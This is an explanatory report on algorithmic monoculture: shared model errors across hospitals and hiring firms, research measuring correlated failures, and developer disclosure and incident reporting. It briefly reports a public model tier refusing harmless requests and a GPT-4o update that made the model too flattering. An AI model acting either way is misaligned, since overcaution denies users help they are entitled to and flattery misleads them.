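However, each tier needs its own tests. A report that the restricted version refuses to write attack code doesn't show what the model could do if someone got past the restrictions, and a test of the less restricted version doesn't show how often the public one refuses harmless requests. The firm behind the patient letters might find that its version won't discuss poisons, but it couldn't check whether the less restricted version would, or whether that version makes more mistakes on other tasks.

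The developer also chooses who gets the less restricted version, and may favour organisations it already knows. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers in 2024 that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to enter the company's access programmes, and say that other applicants sometimes received no reply. Large security companies and government institutes would probably get access under such a system, but a hospital's own security team might not. Hospitals are frequent targets of cyberattacks, so the team would have good reason to test its network with the model's full abilities before a criminal uses a stolen account or an open model to attack it.

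## Who can see the failures that many deployments share?

Suppose an update makes a model confuse "twice a day" with "every two days" in one of every 1,000 Somali letters. Forty hospitals use the letter program, and each sends about 900 Somali letters a month. Together they send about 36 wrong letters in the first month, but about three quarters of the hospitals send one or none. A hospital that finds its single wrong letter has little reason to suspect the model, because doctors and interpreters make such mistakes too.

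All forty hospitals may have tested the program properly and still missed the fault. If a hospital checks 300 letters and finds no errors, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, ten times the rate in this example. A hospital could learn more about its own letters from a larger test, but not whether other hospitals have the same fault. If the hospitals used unrelated programs and each had one bad day a year, a regional interpreting service could help them one at a time, but if they all use the same model, those bad days can fall on the same date and the service might have to help all forty at once.

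Shared errors can also affect the same person repeatedly. A patient whose dialect the model handles badly may get poor-quality letters from the hospital, the pharmacy and the insurer if all three use the same model. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in hiring, where one person applies to many organisations and rejections are easy to count.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

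Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own reviewer or a commercial algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

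Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A ranking is either correct or swaps the best candidate with the worst. Human reviewers make this mistake 20% of the time, independently of each other, and the algorithm makes it 12% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | The other firm uses its own reviewer | The other firm uses the algorithm |
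|---|---|---|
| Own reviewer | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| Algorithm | 6.01 | 5.40 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 5.40, less than the 5.48 each would get if both used their own reviewers. Two reviewers both overlook the best candidate only 4% of the time, so when one firm misses that person, the other usually hires them. When both firms use the algorithm, they miss the best candidate 12% of the time.

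Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the reviewers and still has this effect. A still more accurate algorithm avoids it, and in the example, one with a 10% error rate would give each firm 5.50. The theorem therefore doesn't show that shared algorithms generally make decisions worse, and the loss in the example is under 2%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

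Kleinberg and Raghavan measure welfare by the total value of the people hired, which leaves out the harm to an applicant whom every firm rejects.

### Counting the people whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this harm:

H = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the errors were independent

If systems fail independently, the expected share of people whom all of them fail is the product of their failure rates. Suppose four employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. The expected share wrongly rejected by all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. If all four actually wrongly reject the same 2%, the ratio of the actual share to the expected share is 200. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference.

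A high ratio shows that errors fall on the same people but not why, so it does not prove that the employers share an algorithm. Suppose one applicant in ten has an unusual CV, and each of the four employers separately and wrongly rejects 55% of these applicants and 5% of the others. Each employer wrongly rejects 10% of applicants overall, but about 0.92% of applicants are rejected by all four, which gives a ratio of about 92.

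To investigate the cause, Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of models either on the same records or on separate samples from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, but models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a general-purpose model had less consistent effects. In image tests, models trained from scratch on one small collection of photographs shared more failures than models built on a general-purpose model. The researchers suggest that the general-purpose model's much broader training data may have kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the small collection.

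In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for shared failures in commercial products. They used eleven datasets to compare systems from three companies on each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, emotions in faces and the sentiment of a text. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The systems' error rates imply that these joint failures were between about 3 and about 260 times as frequent as independent errors would predict.

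| Test data | All three systems wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 |
| Spoken digits | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Spoken commands | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |

The ratio can be very large when systems rarely fail, so it needs to be read alongside the actual failure rate. The ratio of 260 applies to 1% of recordings, while the ratio of 5 applies to almost 13%.

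Improving a system did surprisingly little for the people whom every system failed. When Amazon updated its sentiment analysis, it corrected 303 more answers in one set of test data, but none that both competitors had also got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, such cases made up 27% of the errors that the updates could have corrected but only 10% of the corrections.

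### When different models make the same mistakes

These studies used older systems, but today's language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which may explain part of this agreement, but whatever the cause, a deployer who asks a second model for its opinion may get the same wrong answer again.

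Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, used the same basic architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so a firm that bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

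Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore excluded far fewer applicants than using one model, but far more than independent decisions would have. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

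In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the stage of training at which models become more alike. They tested two versions of ten open models, each from a different developer. The base version was trained only to continue text, while the finished version had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and respond well. The models chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other applicant.

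If the models' preferences were like separate coin tosses, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The base versions excluded 5.6% and the finished versions 17.3%. Much of the increase probably came from better judgement, since the finished versions took more account of skills and experience. But bias against older applicants also increased in eight of the ten models. The finished versions excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Developers can therefore make their models fairer to the best-qualified applicants and still introduce the same bias across the industry.

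The models were small enough to run on one specialised chip and were given short profiles instead of full CVs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that shared failures happen in practice. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, whose algorithms assessed applicants for 156 employers based on how they played a set of online games. The algorithms were not language models, but the records cover real people who applied to several employers.

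On average, pymetrics advised against 41.8% of applications. If every position rejected applicants at that rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. The actual figure was 10%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. After allowing for each position's rejection rate, the researchers also found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected from all the positions they applied to than chance would produce.

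They also ran a sample of applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But in a simulation where people applied to a realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere they applied matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This suggests that the common supplier caused the excess in the pymetrics data, though the two datasets also differed in their jobs, applicants and definitions of success.

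*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture excludes more people in the end, and Kim and colleagues' simulation gives one reason. A firm whose favourite candidate goes elsewhere offers the job to somebody lower on its list, so the number of people hired may change little. In the simulation, the applicants who found jobs were happiest with their employers when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

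This reply depends on jobs being scarce, so that when an employer rejects one applicant, another gets the job. Nobody benefits when a hospital's letter tells a patient to take the wrong dose, so the case against shared failures is simpler for patient letters than for hiring.

### Several models, deliberate variation and human review

Using more than one model reduces errors less when the models share a misunderstanding. Suppose the letter program gets the dose wrong in 2% of letters and the hospital adds a second model to check them. If the checker misses 10% of the wrong doses, 0.2% of letters will still contain one. If it misses 60% because it shares the first model's misunderstanding, 1.2% will.

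Kim and colleagues found this weakness when they had models mark each other's answers. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A simple comparison of the numbers in the letter with those in the notes avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on a language model's understanding.

A person who compares several models' answers faces a similar limit. Toups and colleagues found that the share of cases all three systems got wrong was often about half the error rate of the best system. When it was, even someone who always knew which system to trust could have eliminated only about half of the best system's errors.

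Variety can also reduce accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, even though these models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models. A hospital that chose a weaker model just to differ from its neighbours would probably send more wrong letters.

Organisations could also vary how they use the same model. Kim and colleagues cite research in which changing a model's prompt or its temperature, a setting that controls randomness, did not fix the sameness of its output. Random variation might help an applicant who narrowly misses every shortlist, but choosing a patient's dose at random has no benefit for the patient.

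Bone and colleagues recommend that companies vary post-training by creating their own training examples instead of relying on the same public collections. This fits their finding that models become more alike at that stage. But in the one family of models whose training they could follow step by step, the step that added most of the age bias also did most to improve the model's judgement of qualifications. They did not test whether different examples would remove the bias and keep the improvement. Few small firms could afford to create such examples, so the remedy is mainly for developers.

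Human review works best where people and models make different mistakes, which is not always the case. People also make the same mistakes as each other. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with models that classify pictures of skin disease, the dermatologists' results were more alike than the models'. However, the models agreed more on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists showed no such difference. A dermatologist might therefore catch some errors that another model would repeat.

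In hiring, human reviewers may never see the people whom an algorithm rejects. The positions in the pymetrics data received an average of 2,404 applications each, so at the average rejection rate about 1,000 people per position failed the first stage. An employer could ask its staff to read 50 of the rejected applications, chosen at random. If one rejection in ten was a mistake, they would find about five mistakes, enough to reveal a problem but little help to the other 95 or so people wrongly rejected. Research on human reviewers who use algorithmic advice has produced mixed results. Some studies that Bommasani and colleagues cite found that following the algorithm led to better or less conventional hires, while another found that people who used an algorithm discriminated more than people who decided alone.

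### What only the developer can supply

A hospital cannot learn from any of these remedies how many others rely on the same model. The software firm knows its own customers but not those of its competitors. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has the widest view, since it knows which accounts use each version and how heavily. But one account may serve forty hospitals, and the developer may not know what the requests are for unless the software firm tells it. When others run a model from published weights, its developer lacks even the account and usage information.

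The pymetrics study shows that a supplier's records can reveal a great deal, but only if they are analyzed in enough detail. Each employer saw only its own applicants, while pymetrics could follow the same person from one employer to another. The company's researchers had published an analysis that combined all positions, and in it no group's success rate fell below 80% of the highest group's, the usual American threshold for investigating discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below that threshold for Black applicants, by a statistically significant margin. Similarly, a developer that tracked only its model's overall error rate could miss a serious fault in how the model handles Somali.

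To reveal dependence on a model, a developer would have to report how much each sector uses it and which versions the products run on. It could publish ranges, such as "100 to 500 medical products use this version", and give the authorities the names in confidence. A regulator that learned of a fault would then know roughly how many products might be affected and whom to warn. Deployers could see whether a supposed alternative to their product runs on the same model.

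Market shares alone are a poor guide to which failures deployments share. Bommasani and colleagues point out that one company's models may reject different people, and that models from separate companies may reject the same people. Someone has to give the models the same cases and compare their errors. Kim and colleagues note that public leaderboard operators could do this with the model answers they already have. Bone and colleagues want regulators to do it for hiring, with standard tests that show how similar different firms' biases are.

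Developers publish little that would help others see shared failures. According to Wan and colleagues, how models are used after release, and with what effects, are among the subjects companies are most secretive about. They do not expect market forces to bring more disclosure on many of these subjects. Raman and colleagues mention one useful effort, the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the effects of AI as it spreads through important sectors. Such an index can show that hospitals are using AI more, but a regulator handling a fault also needs to know which products depend on the faulty model version.

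### Incident reports that reach other deployers

Finding out who has been harmed requires reports from the places where the harm occurs, even if the developer has a complete list of customers. Ideally, the first hospital to find the wrong dose would tell the software firm, which would tell the developer. The developer would check whether the fault comes from the model and, if so, warn every firm that uses that version. The other hospitals could then look for the same mistake in letters they have already sent. The warning would need to include only the model version, the language and the kind of error, not the patient's records.

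The law covers only part of this route. The serious-incident rules in the EU, California and New York require reports to governments, but they do not require the developer to warn its other customers. The EU's complaint channel for downstream providers deals with breaches of the law, and a model can make a mistake without its developer breaking any law.

A fault may also do a lot of damage without causing any serious incident. Raman and colleagues criticise the EU's Code of Practice for concentrating on serious incidents and malfunctions instead of the combined effect of many biased answers. If 10,000 patients each slightly misunderstand a letter and recover a few days late as a result, probably nobody will file a report.

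There is little public evidence of how well the reporting works. After the attacks by AI agents in 2026, the AI Office had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests that its information was incomplete even about events that made headlines. An error such as a mistranslated dose attracts far less attention. OpenAI noticed within days that a GPT-4o update had made the model too flattering, but that was in its own product, which had hundreds of millions of users.

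Many experts nevertheless think sharing information about incidents would help. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked specialists to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public health and safety such as chemical or biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. Between 70% and 91%, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Between 62% and 87% said the same of external audits before release, and almost two-thirds of respondents put these audits among their ten preferred measures.

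These figures measure opinion, not results. Only 76 of the 303 experts approached (25%) took part, and the other 227 may think differently. People from industry made up 17.2% of those approached but only 7.9% of those who answered, so the survey provides little evidence about what carrying out the measures would be like. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for legal duties on developers.

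Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing ideas, but they exclude many of the reasons a reporting scheme might fail. Companies may hide incidents for fear of lawsuits, and a regulator with few staff may not read the reports it receives. Several respondents raised such problems in their comments. They wanted clear procedures, incentives to report and the inclusion of near misses, as in aviation, and one warned that too many reports could overwhelm recipients. They also worried that audits lack standard methods and that auditors might not be independent.

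The survey also described incident sharing as disclosure to "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments", and it did not ask whether a developer should warn the other 39 hospitals.
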